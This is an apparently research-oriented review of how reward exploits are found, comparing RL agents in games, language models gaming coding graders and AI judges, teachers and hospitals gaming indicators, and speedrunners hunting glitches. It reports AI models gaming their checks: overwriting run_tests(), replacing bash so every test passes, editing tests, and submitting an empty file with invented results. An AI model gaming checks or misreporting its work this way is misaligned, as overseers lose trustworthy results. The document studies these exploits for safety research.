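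Researchers can avoid the selection problem by planting bugs and counting how many an agent finds. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) did this in Ms. Pac-Man and in CartPole, a simple game about balancing a pole on a cart. An agent that acted at random rarely found the planted bugs in 1,000 episodes, partly because it lost too quickly to reach them. In CartPole, finding the bugs on both sides meant moving the cart one way and then the other without dropping the pole, which is hard even for a person. Here p depends mostly on how well the agent plays. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a newer benchmark with 124 planted bugs in 30 games at three levels of difficulty.

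Planted bugs have a drawback of their own. People choose them, so they may differ from the flaws that nobody thought of.

### Searching games for bugs on purpose

Game companies now use this kind of search to test their products. For example, in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at Electronic Arts trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They limited the agents to a human player's controls and reaction speed so that a person could repeat whatever the agents found.

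Twenty agents first trained separately, each with different random numbers. Each run took between 16 and 152 minutes on one PC. Nine agents learned the same snapshot from the left of the goal, and eleven learned the same backhand shot from the right. Since none of the 20 runs ended with a third strategy, the chance that any single run would is probably below 14 percent. More runs of the same search would mostly have found the same two shots.

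The agents had settled on whatever strategy scored best, so Fuchs and colleagues changed the reward. After each agent finished training, they recorded the position and type of its usual shot. The next agent got no reward for a goal scored with the same type of shot from within two metres of that position. A sequence of ten agents took 14 hours and found both earlier shots and eight more strategies. A sequence of 30 took 48 hours. The average time per agent rose only from 84 to 96 minutes, so the later strategies were not drastically harder to find, although some may have been weaker.

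When Fuchs and colleagues first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the agents' strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found in sessions lasting hours. The exploits were still there because the experiment used an outdated version of the game. This is one of the few direct comparisons between people and RL agents searching the same game, and it gives little support to the idea that agents find things people can't. The agents mainly saved the testers from repeating the same work after every change to the goalkeeper. They surprised the researchers by scoring some goals without shooting, but the researchers did not publish which strategies the developers counted as exploits, to avoid helping players cheat.

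*Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) points out that agents trained to play well may be poor at finding bugs, and that agents trained to seek out new situations can stop learning properly when the game is faulty. *CA2* (2026) says most earlier testing agents tried to visit as many different game states as possible, while its own agent also uses information about which functions in the game's code are running. Both approaches reward exploration, which can raise p for bugs that earn no points.

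Language models can test games without being trained on them. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, built an agent at Riot Games that completed the main quest of a role-playing game without a walkthrough. They made the game and never published it, so the model could not have read about it. A typical run with combat switched off cost 69 cents. When something seems wrong, the agent reports what it expected and what happened instead. It can report a door that won't open, which an agent trained only on the score would have no reason to return to.

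## Exploits found in the graders of language models

A language model starts RL after training on a vast amount of text, including code, test suites and accounts of people cheating, whereas an agent that learns a game from scratch starts with random moves. This earlier training can change p, the chance that one rollout contains a given exploit, by many orders of magnitude. A program typing random characters would produce "def run_tests():", the opening line of a test function in Python, about once in 4 × 10³¹ tries. Before any training with a particular grader, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, tried to replace that grader's test function in about one in 1,100 answers.

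Prior training can also make an exploit rarer. Some AI judges accept a lone "{" as a correct answer. A random keypress would produce it about once in 95 tries, but the small model that Lyu and colleagues sampled gave this or any similar non-answer only about once in 9,200 responses, because it had learned to answer mathematics questions with mathematics.

### Overwriting the tests

The figure for Qwen3-4B comes from an experiment with medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. A model could pass by writing its own run_tests(), the same loophole as in most of the runs by Deng and colleagues. The prompt named the function but did not suggest replacing it. An engineer who loads the tests before the submitted code could easily create this loophole by accident.

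Each training step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems. The model began to overwrite the tests regularly after 80 to 100 steps, or about 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. By the end of training, it passed about 79 percent of the evaluation problems only because it had substituted its own test function. On another 14 percent, it solved the problem but still replaced the function. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never did either.

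Search probably took up only a small part of those 80 to 100 steps. If p was 0.09 percent, there was a 95 percent chance that the exploit would turn up within 3,300 rollouts, or 13 steps. The 0.09 percent includes attempts that would have earned nothing, but even if only half of them worked, search would have taken 26 steps at the same odds. The remaining steps went into amplification. The agents in the hide-and-seek experiment needed about 15,000 times as many episodes before box surfing became established, partly because they first had to learn to move around.

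The first rewarded cases may not have involved any plan to cheat, because programmers often write tests along with their code and the prompt supplied a name for the function. To check whether the model had misunderstood the task, the researchers tried one prompt that explained how the function should behave and another that said defining it would override the evaluation. The model learned to exploit the grader with both prompts, but with the first it did so in only about 21 percent of its answers. The researchers ran each variation only once.

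### One trick that passes every test

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two much larger open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of coding environments with flawed graders. They did not tell the models about the flaws, but they set up the training to encourage exploration.

One of these environments was designed so that no single exploit would work on every problem. The tests ran differently from problem to problem, and the model could not always overwrite the test files. But every test was a command that reported success by returning exit code zero. GPT-OSS learned to replace bash, the program that runs such commands, with a dummy program that always returned zero, so every test passed.

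To do this, the model had to combine the facts that bash is an ordinary file, that it had permission to change that file, that the grader relied on it, and that zero means success. A random search would almost never combine them. Each fact is familiar to a model that has learned how computers work, so the exploit may need only one unusual idea.

Even so, the bash trick did not become the most common exploit. GPT-OSS more often overwrote test code or looked up the expected output, and Kimi most often wrote the expected output directly into its program. Yudelson and Ivanov think the bash trick might have become dominant with longer training. GRPO would explain why it spread slowly, since the trick would have an advantage mainly on problems where simpler exploits failed.

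In 2025 Bowen Baker and other researchers at OpenAI described exploits that worked across the training environments of a coding model. An exploit is particularly easy to reinforce when problems share testing software, because each problem gives the model another chance to find it and be rewarded. Yudelson and Ivanov give the example of raising an error that tells the testing software to skip a test, an exploit that always earned the maximum score in some earlier studies.

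### Open loopholes that training missed

Sometimes RL misses an exploit that seems just as easy. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that required combining a set of numbers to reach a target. One file contained the numbers and the target, another contained the test, and the models could edit both. They could solve the puzzle, change it to an easier one, or rewrite the test so that it always passed. The proxy reward depended on the test, while the researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle.

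Eight models were trained by RL alone, with five passes over 4,000 puzzles. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at solving the puzzles. The exploit took a single edit to a file the model could already see, so these six probably missed it because they rarely tried it or because honest solutions earned enough reward.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the models that had not learned to cheat some examples to imitate. They had another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, generate about 16,000 attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Filtering training data this way is common, but it also kept about 190 attempts, or 1.2 percent, in which o4-mini had cheated, as it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

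After imitating these examples and then training with RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80 to 90 percent of rollouts at their peak. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and the smaller Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. A separate test varied the share of cheating in a set of 2,000 examples. Llama3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent whether the share was 5, 10 or 20 percent, though it got there sooner when the share was higher. The 5 percent set had 100 cheating examples, fewer than the roughly 190 in the original data, so the share of cheating seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

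The examples also affected which exploit the models used, although both exploits were equally available to both models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned through RL alone, cheated by changing the target to a number it could reach and never edited the test when it cheated.

EleutherAI had even more trouble getting models to cheat. Before the fine-tuning study described earlier, its researchers tried RL on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, mainly with the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. They tried both single attempts and repeated attempts with feedback, and varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for exploits. Even the slow rise was somewhat overstated, because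 some of the apparent exploits were honest attempts with bugs that a weak checker had missed.

The group then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent. This unprompted rate is what p measures, and it differed by at least a factor of five even though the two models were about equally able to find exploits.

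EleutherAI suspects that this difference explains its failed RL runs. It can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B also belongs to the Qwen 3 family and learned to overwrite run_tests() within 100 steps. The design of the environments probably mattered too, since overwriting run_tests() worked on every problem, while EleutherAI's problems required 26 different types of exploit. A reward for one type might have done little to encourage the others.

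Kimi also never found an exploit in one of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments, where GPT-OSS learned to make the testing software skip all the tests. This may be because the researchers had more difficulty finding good training settings for Kimi. In a maze environment that the researchers used only for testing, the trained models could search the files for the reward function and notice its flaw. The models seldom looked, but when they did, they exploited the flaw.

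### Giving the model the idea

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether models that learn to exploit graders also begin to misbehave in other ways, for example by sabotaging work. They used coding environments from Anthropic's own training. They needed a model that reliably learned the exploits, but according to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly had a very hard time getting Claude to find them without help. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore either described the exploits in the prompt or first trained the model on made-up documents about them. Their experiments provide good evidence about what happens once a model has learned about an exploit, but little evidence about how often RL would find one unaided.

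The UK's AI Security Institute repeated both versions with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, generated about 70,000 fake documents, such as blog posts and research papers, that described three exploits. They argue that this imitates what could easily happen by accident, since real documents about exploits can end up in training data. They then trained the models on programming problems where all three exploits were possible.

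| Information about the exploits | Olmo 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | learned to exploit the grader | did not learn |
| Description in the prompt, with a request not to use them | learned with most training settings | learned with most training settings |
| Both | learned to exploit the grader | learned to exploit the grader |

The documents taught the models how the exploits worked. Before RL, this knowledge mostly did not make the models more likely to use the exploits unless the prompt mildly encouraged them to. A description in the prompt may work better because it shows the model the exploit in every rollout, even though the same prompt asks the model not to use it.

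In this experiment, GPT-OSS-120B did not learn to exploit the grader after training on documents about the exploits, but in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment it found exploits without them. Their environments were more varied, and they adjusted the mixture during training. A model can learn an easy exploit first and then try related ones on harder problems, so p for a difficult exploit may depend on what else is in the training set.

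Teaching a model that cheating is wrong does not reliably keep p low once training rewards cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a written set of rules, including never to game an evaluation. They then trained it with RL in some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments, and it still learned to exploit coding tests. However, it cheated less than the ordinary model on simple text tasks that looked quite different from the training environments.

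### Flaws in AI judges

A judge model can have unknown biases, so its scores may rise because the trained model is exploiting them or because the answers are getting better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) train a model against one judge and have three judges from other model families assess the results to help tell these apart.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead planted their own biases in a system called CHERRL. One judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and another added a bonus if the answer contained a particular feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B separately with each bias on two kinds of task, which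 gave eight settings.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Blessings | – | none |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
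| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Fixed format | – | none |

Onset here is the step at which the bonus clearly separates the two judges' scores and the feature is common among high-scoring answers, so these figures are not directly comparable with SimHack's. In answers about health, blessings reached onset sooner than any other feature, but they never reached it in the instruction-following tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced the feature too rarely in the two settings without an onset, and that training might have needed many more steps to find it.

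The odds ratio helps explain the other differences. It compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploit had spread. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers, so training reinforces it along with them, even without the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the ordinary reward discouraged it. Within each type of task, a lower ratio went with a later onset. But there were only six cases, and features that were more common at the start would also tend to spread sooner.

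Some features were also harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the fixed format only 66 percent of the time and each of the other three at least 95 percent of the time. The format spread much more slowly after onset. In the instruction-following tasks, it took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers, and a larger bonus made almost no difference.

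Lyu and colleagues used judges with real flaws but had to make the exploits more common by adding strings such as "{" and "Thought process:" to a small model's fine-tuning data before training the model with GRPO. Use of an exploit rose sharply in 12 of their main runs. In all 12, it was the exploit that they had calculated would earn the most rewards per step at the start. Choosing the exploit with the highest acceptance rate from the judge would have been right in only six. All 12 cases involved hard problems, on which the model had few legitimate successes to compete with the exploit.

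Without these additions to the training data, no exploit became common. In one such run, the model produced only five answers of the relevant kinds in 76,800 attempts, although the judge accepted some of these strings on more than 60 percent of problems. In the main runs, each successful exploit had earned at least 234 rewards before it became common. The model probably discovered the loophole in this run too, but it earned at most five rewards from it, which were too few to reinforce the behavior.

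Later judges may have fewer of these flaws. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 85 percent of problems but almost none of the other strings. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of them on more than 1.5 percent of problems. But all these strings come from published lists, so a judge that rejects them could still accept others that nobody has tried.

A flaw that nobody had planted became visible to the public in 2026, when several versions of ChatGPT started mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, and the habit spread when OpenAI used their answers to train further models. This exploit was probably easy to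 discover, since a playful answer might mention a goblin anyway. As with the planted words in Prime Intellect's experiments, training only had to make an existing behaviour more common.

### Comparing models before and after RL

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared how often four pairs of open models exploited flawed tasks before and after developers trained them to reason with RL. The eight tasks included programming problems with one incorrect test, and a sales job in which the model could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. The rate of exploitation rose in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent. On average, it rose by 301 percent in the coding tasks and 43 percent in the others.

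Cheating rose more in coding, which is consistent with developers often using coding problems for RL. But some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tests to cheat, so part of the increase may come from greater ability. In one pair, the later model had also gone through another form of preference training.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitation, used exploits in 0.6 percent of tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning (RL), used them in 13.9 percent. In one case, R1-Zero read the program that checked its submission and saw that the program never opened the file containing the trained model. R1-Zero then submitted an empty model file and invented the results. Because the two models differ in all of their later training,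 Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence of an association between RL and cheating, not as a controlled test of RL alone.

Khursheed and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training GPT-OSS-20B themselves. They tested it on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, and it cheated on 3 percent of them before RL in the flawed environments and 38 percent afterwards. The tasks were not part of its training, so it had learned more than answers to particular problems. Because the researchers chose environments that rewarded cheating, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

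The exploit rates of finished models vary widely between benchmarks and depend as much on the tests as on the models. Thaman's 13 models ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the overall rate was 57 percent. A Claude Opus model had the highest rate, 76 percent, and a Kimi model the lowest, 21 percent. Telling the agents about a rule for validating their results lowered the overall rate only from 60 to 54 percent.

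Rates also depend on the kind of exploit. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted four kinds in text-based games and tested 12 models. On average, the models exploited a bug in the game's code in 35 percent of trials but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the answer but exploited the bug in 28 percent of trials, so a model's low rate for one exploit is poor evidence about its rate for another.

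In another test, Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, while remembering the earlier games. The models that cheated often played several games before they found the file with the answer. Once a model had opened the file, it almost always did so again in later games. This happened without any RL update because the record of the earlier games stayed in the model's context, and clearing that record would have made it search for the file again.

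### Blind search, prior knowledge and reasoning

Blind search explains some of these discoveries. Overwriting run_tests() had a probability p of nearly 10⁻³ at the start, so ordinary sampling was enough to find it. The same run would very probably have missed an exploit a thousand times rarer. None of these experiments shows a language model finding an exploit through hundreds of millions of trials, as the hide-and-seek agents did.

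Prior knowledge seems to explain most of the difference between exploits that a model finds quickly and those it misses. The best evidence is the Countdown-Code experiment, in which the puzzles, the loophole and the RL method stayed the same but a small number of cheating examples led some models to exploit the test heavily. These examples showed the models how to cheat and made them more likely to do it. The experiments with documents suggest that knowing how an exploit works is often not enough, since both GPT-OSS models knew about the exploits and still failed to learn them through RL.

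The evidence about reasoning is weaker. Thaman found an explicit justification in the reasoning behind 72 percent of exploits, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before exploiting a grader in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. But these models had already learned to cheat, and their first exploits may have come about differently. Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite run_tests() even though its reasoning mode was switched off. In EleutherAI's later fine-tuning study, many of the earliest exploits also looked like accidents.

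Letting models reason more had only a small effect on how often they cheated in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests. All six models with adjustable reasoning cheated more often at the high setting than at the low one, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as at either setting.

Reasoning probably matters most for exploits that take several steps in an unfamiliar system. Replacing bash is the best example, although a model could also have learned about similar tricks from its training data. Beigi and colleagues found that models trained with RL learn to predict what a flawed grader will accept before they visibly begin to exploit it. A model that can do this can choose its next attempt more intelligently than by varying it at random.

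A reasoning agent can also search for exploits within a single rollout. Yudelson and Ivanov saw their trained models try one exploit after another until something worked. If an agent tries ten independent ideas in a rollout and each has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 9.6 percent. The rollout is still one training episode, so the number of episodes understates how much such an agent has searched.

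## How people who game indicators search

A teacher whose pupils take one important test a year has perhaps 30 chances to game it in a career, while an RL agent gets millions of tries. Getting caught can also end the teacher's career. With so few tries, a person should almost never find a rare exploit by chance. People still corrupt indicators, but mostly with exploits that are easy to think of.

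### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In the 1990s, elementary pupils in Chicago took a yearly multiple-choice test and marked their answers on sheets for a scanner. Before handing the sheets in, school staff erased stray pencil marks and darkened faint answers. A teacher who wanted higher scores only had to change some wrong answers to right ones during this cleanup.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for two signs of teacher cheating in eight years of test answers from about 5,000 classes a year. One was an unusually large rise in a class's scores, followed by a very small rise or a fall the next year. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to several questions in a row, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

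Either sign can have an innocent cause, such as a good teacher or a term spent on fractions. The two signs were almost unrelated in most classes, but among the classes with the strangest answers, sudden rises were far more common than this weak relationship predicted. Jacob and Levitt counted the excess as cheating and estimated that 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classes cheated on at least one of four tests each year, depending on the cutoffs.

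In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting over 100 classes under supervision, a few weeks after the regular test. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, twice the city average, and lost 16.2 of those points on the retest. Classes with large gains but normal answers kept their gains. But the method misses a lot of moderate cheating. When they altered six answers for half the pupils in a class, it caught fewer than 60 percent of cases, so the true share of cheating classes is probably higher than the method finds.

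Cheating also rose with the stakes, as Campbell's law predicts. From 1996, a school went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils met national reading norms, and the city could then replace its staff. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. Cheating increased in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones. In a class one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 percent. These are large effects for fairly mild threats, since the city did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during those years.

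Teachers seem to have cheated less when it took a little more work. Cheating was 65 percent less likely in classes that combined two grades, probably because their teachers would have had to alter two different tests.

Jacob and Levitt left out a milder trick that they describe as quite prevalent. The test had no penalty for guessing, and in many classes nearly every pupil's sheet ended in a long string of the same letter, apparently because teachers had filled in the blanks or told pupils to. A teacher could defend this as good test-taking advice, which may be why it was common.

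### Targets in the English health service

From 2001, the British government gave health service organisations in England yearly star ratings. Managers who missed important targets risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence from inspectors, auditors and surveys on how organisations responded.

Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts, which run the service, had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. Hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and count them as beds.

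Some of the gaming caused serious harm. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations gamed their targets. The lower figure matches spot checks at 41 trusts, where auditors found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. Nobody audited the data systematically, so the overall share is unknown. Bevan and Hood expect it to grow as honest managers see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming too.

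### Knowing about an exploit and using it

People can think of erasing a wrong answer or recording a nine-minute journey as eight without massive trial and error. If all the teachers in Chicago had thought of changing answers and about 5 percent did it, more chances to discover the trick would not have led to more cheating. Higher stakes did lead to more, which suggests that cheating was limited mainly by teachers' willingness to do it.

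We can't tell from the figures how much of the restraint came from conscience and how much from fear of getting caught. Some teachers also had little to gain, because their pupils already scored well. But ignorance is a poor explanation for why most teachers left the answers alone.

An RL agent trained from scratch has no conscience or career to keep it from gaming its reward, and punishment affects it only if the designers build a penalty into that reward. Finding an exploit is therefore a much larger part of the difficulty for the agent than it is for a person.

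### When the rules allow exploits

Speedrunners compete to finish video games as fast as possible. In the Any% category, they may use any glitch, so they have no reason to feel guilty about it, and they lose only time when an attempt fails. This makes speedrunning a good test of whether people who are willing to use rare exploits can find them.

*Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) examines 237 known glitches in four Super Mario games. It notes that glitch hunters rarely use fuzzing. Instead, they take the game's program apart to see how it works and try to recreate glitches that others have reported. Sometimes they repeat the same actions in case something goes wrong.

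*Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) says that techniques such as passing through walls often require extensive knowledge of a game's logic or code. According to *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025), speedrunners look for glitches and share them with their community, so each player can start from what others have found.

### The barrier in The Wind Waker

Partway through The Wind Waker, a Zelda game released for the GameCube in 2002, the player reaches a bridge to the final area. A magic barrier blocks the bridge until the player has completed hours of other tasks. Speedrunners spent years looking for a way past the barrier.

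The method that finally worked fills up the game's memory until there is no room for the barrier. The player dragonbane0, in *Actor Unloading*, explains how:

1. While Link is in mid-air, the player holds the bow button, presses another button for a single frame and switches back to the bow. This leaves an arrow stuck in Link's hand, where it takes up memory. The player repeats the trick to add more arrows.
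2. When memory is nearly full, new objects fail to load properly. In the Japanese version, the game sets aside some memory for each failed object but then loses track of it and never frees it.
3. This lost memory stays unavailable when Link moves to another area. Once enough has built up, the barrier cannot load and Link can walk across the bridge.

The community website ZeldaSpeedRuns has a dated history of the search.

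| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | MajoraMIM gets behind the first of the barrier's invisible walls |
| October 2012 | abahbob tests a theory involving a fake death |
| May 2016 | dragonbane0 suggests preventing the barrier from loading |
| 27 June 2019 | R3D discovers the arrow trick |
| 2 July 2019 | LegendofLinkk repeats it and shows that it fills memory quickly |
| 5 July 2019 | dragonbane0 gets past the barrier |

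The search ended nine years after the first partial success and three years after the right theory, but only eight days after the arrow trick. By 28 July, four players had broken the speed record seven times between them, lowering it from 3 hours 48 minutes to 1 hour 15 minutes with the help of related memory tricks.

This exploit would probably have been hard to find by blind search, because sticking an arrow in Link's hand earns nothing by itself and the screen shows little sign that memory is filling up. The players could see that the trick was useful because they already had a theory about what full memory would do.

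Luck played a larger part in the HD remake for a later console, where Link can slide very fast. In August 2016, after the community had searched for about five years, a player called LinkOscuro slid through the barrier. Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* mentions a bounty of at least $800 for getting through. Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning* reports that nobody could repeat it reliably until April 2017, when another player, Girtana1, got through while software was recording the controller inputs. *After Nearly 15 Years, Barrier Skipping is Possible in The Wind Waker* (Raine, 2017) reports that the record then fell by about two hours.

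People can also lose an exploit after finding it. In August 2007, a player described on a forum how to keep Link rising through the air by pressing the attack button rapidly just after he dies. Nobody took notice. Another player found the same trick in June 2010, and within a day the community had used it to skip two parts of the game.

### Tool-assisted runs

Some players build a run in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. They can advance the game one frame at a time, save its state and return to that state after a mistake, much as Go-Explore does. Each return counts as a "re-record".

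One such run finishes Ocarina of Time, another Zelda game, in 6 minutes 37 seconds. According to its notes on the website TASVideos, players had seen a related oddity in 2007 but didn't understand it. In October 2019, a player noticed that an object caught by Link's boomerang turned into a door when he changed rooms. By then, players had much better tools for viewing the game's memory. They worked out that the game was still writing data to the place where the old object had been, and about a month later they were using this to run their own code.

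Near the end of the run, the game treats the button presses on two controllers as program instructions for six frames. Each controller's input on each frame is a 4-byte number, so a random guess would match the right one at most about once in a billion tries, and the run uses 12 such inputs. Other inputs might also work, but guessing would still be hopeless. The run took only about 20,000 re-records because its makers knew how the game stores and executes its instructions.

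Other players automate the search. Published runs on TASVideos average 209,499 re-records, according to the site's movie statistics, but automated searches distort this figure. A 76-second run of the game Sprilo has about 157,500 re-records per frame, or 718 million in total. A person making one every second would need almost 23 years to make that many. Users in the forum thread *Movie statistics and rerecords* point out that some counts have been lost or altered, so they are only a rough guide to effort. Still, the Sprilo run shows that people can use blind search on a scale similar to RL, although a re-record may repeat only a few frames, while an RL episode covers a whole attempt.

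### How the searches compare

| | Employee gaming an indicator | Speedrunners | RL agent starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | Often a few a year | Thousands, or many millions with automated search | Up to hundreds of millions |
| Cost of a failed try | Possibly a reputation or a job | Time, and very little of it with saved states | Computing time |
| Punishment and conscience | Hold many people back | Matter little, because the rules allow glitches | No effect unless the reward includes a penalty |
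| Memory of others | Colleagues and records can expose the attempt | Other players build on earlier reports | A reset removes all traces from the environment |
| How an exploit spreads | People copy each other, often in secret | Players share videos, forum posts and guides | Training updates the policy's parameters |

Records kept by others can count against a person who games an indicator for years afterward. Jacob and Levitt could detect cheating partly because the school system kept each pupil's later scores, and Chicago used their retests to begin disciplinary action against teachers, principals and other staff. In speedrunning, such records help the search, because an unexplained glitch from 2007 can become useful 12 years later.

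People find difficult exploits mainly by insight and spread them by imitation. One success can be enough for others to copy an exploit if somebody understands it or has recorded the inputs. An RL agent with no prior knowledge finds exploits by repeated trial and error, and training usually has to reward an exploit many times before it becomes common. Engineers can then copy the trained policy exactly, while a person who copies a difficult trick still has to practise it. Language models combine the two kinds of search, since they can get an idea from human writing and RL can then reinforce it.

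Insight works best for finding long, exact sequences that earn nothing until the end, provided someone has a theory of how the system works. It also carries over between systems. A fast way of moving that one player discovered in the Zelda game Skyward Sword later worked in The Wind Waker.

Trying many times works best for finding exploits that look pointless but are common enough for random variation to reach, such as the overflow in Feldt's aircraft simulator. It also works when nobody notices why the score went up, as with the blinking platforms in Q*bert.

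Even a community that studies a game for decades can miss a simple glitch. In Zelda II (1987), Link has to place six crystals in six statues. If the player restarts the game just after a crystal leaves Link's hands, Link can place another in the same statue. In *Newly discovered Zelda II glitch*, Arc describes how two players found this in November 2020 while working on a program that shuffles the game's contents. The glitch shortened Arc's tool-assisted run by more than three and a half minutes. An agent that started repeatedly from a saved state beside the first statue might have found it quickly by pressing buttons at random. But its designers would have had to reward it for placing crystals, because the time saved appears only much later in the game.

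## Does any exploit make corruption near-certain?

The claim that corruption is near-certain wherever an exploit exists depends on an argument with five premises:

1. The environment, the game or the grader has an exploit.
2. The policy can reach the exploit, so its per-episode probability, p, is above zero.
3. The agent gets far more than 1/p episodes.
4. The exploit pays more than the policy already earns.
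5. Nobody closes the loophole in time.

If all five hold, the agent will almost surely find the exploit, training will reinforce it, and the measure becomes corrupt. The argument also assumes that training continues long enough after the discovery for the exploit to spread.

The claim that any exploit makes corruption near-certain is a strong one, because the other four premises would have to hold almost every time the first one does. If the premises were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time. In practice they are linked, since a more capable agent, for example, can reach more exploits and may also be harder to catch using them.

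### Almost every proxy has a reversal

The best support for premise 1 is a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. It shows that a proxy and a true reward almost always rank some pair of policies differently if the agent may use any policy, including random ones. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable.

Random policies matter because a proxy can misrank them even when it ranks every outcome correctly. Suppose an agent can go to one of three places, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy rewards of 0, 6 and 10. The proxy puts the places in the right order. An agent that tosses a coin between the worst place and the best one averages 5 on both rewards. Always going to the middle place earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 6, so the coin toss is better by the true reward but worse by the proxy. This reversal could not occur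 if the agent had to pick one place and go there every time.

Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies allows at least one interesting proxy without reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from their proof. It also shows that there is no such guarantee, even for a finite set of policies, when the reward is right but the simulator is wrong about what happens next. Even with the guarantee, designers would still have to pick the right proxy, and a neural network can represent too many policies for anyone to compare them all.

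However, a reversal is much weaker than an exploit. In the example, an agent that maximises the proxy goes to the best place every time, as the designers wanted. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether a proxy with reversals can be safe under limited optimisation.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. The proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but the policy that maximises average speed does worse than human drivers.

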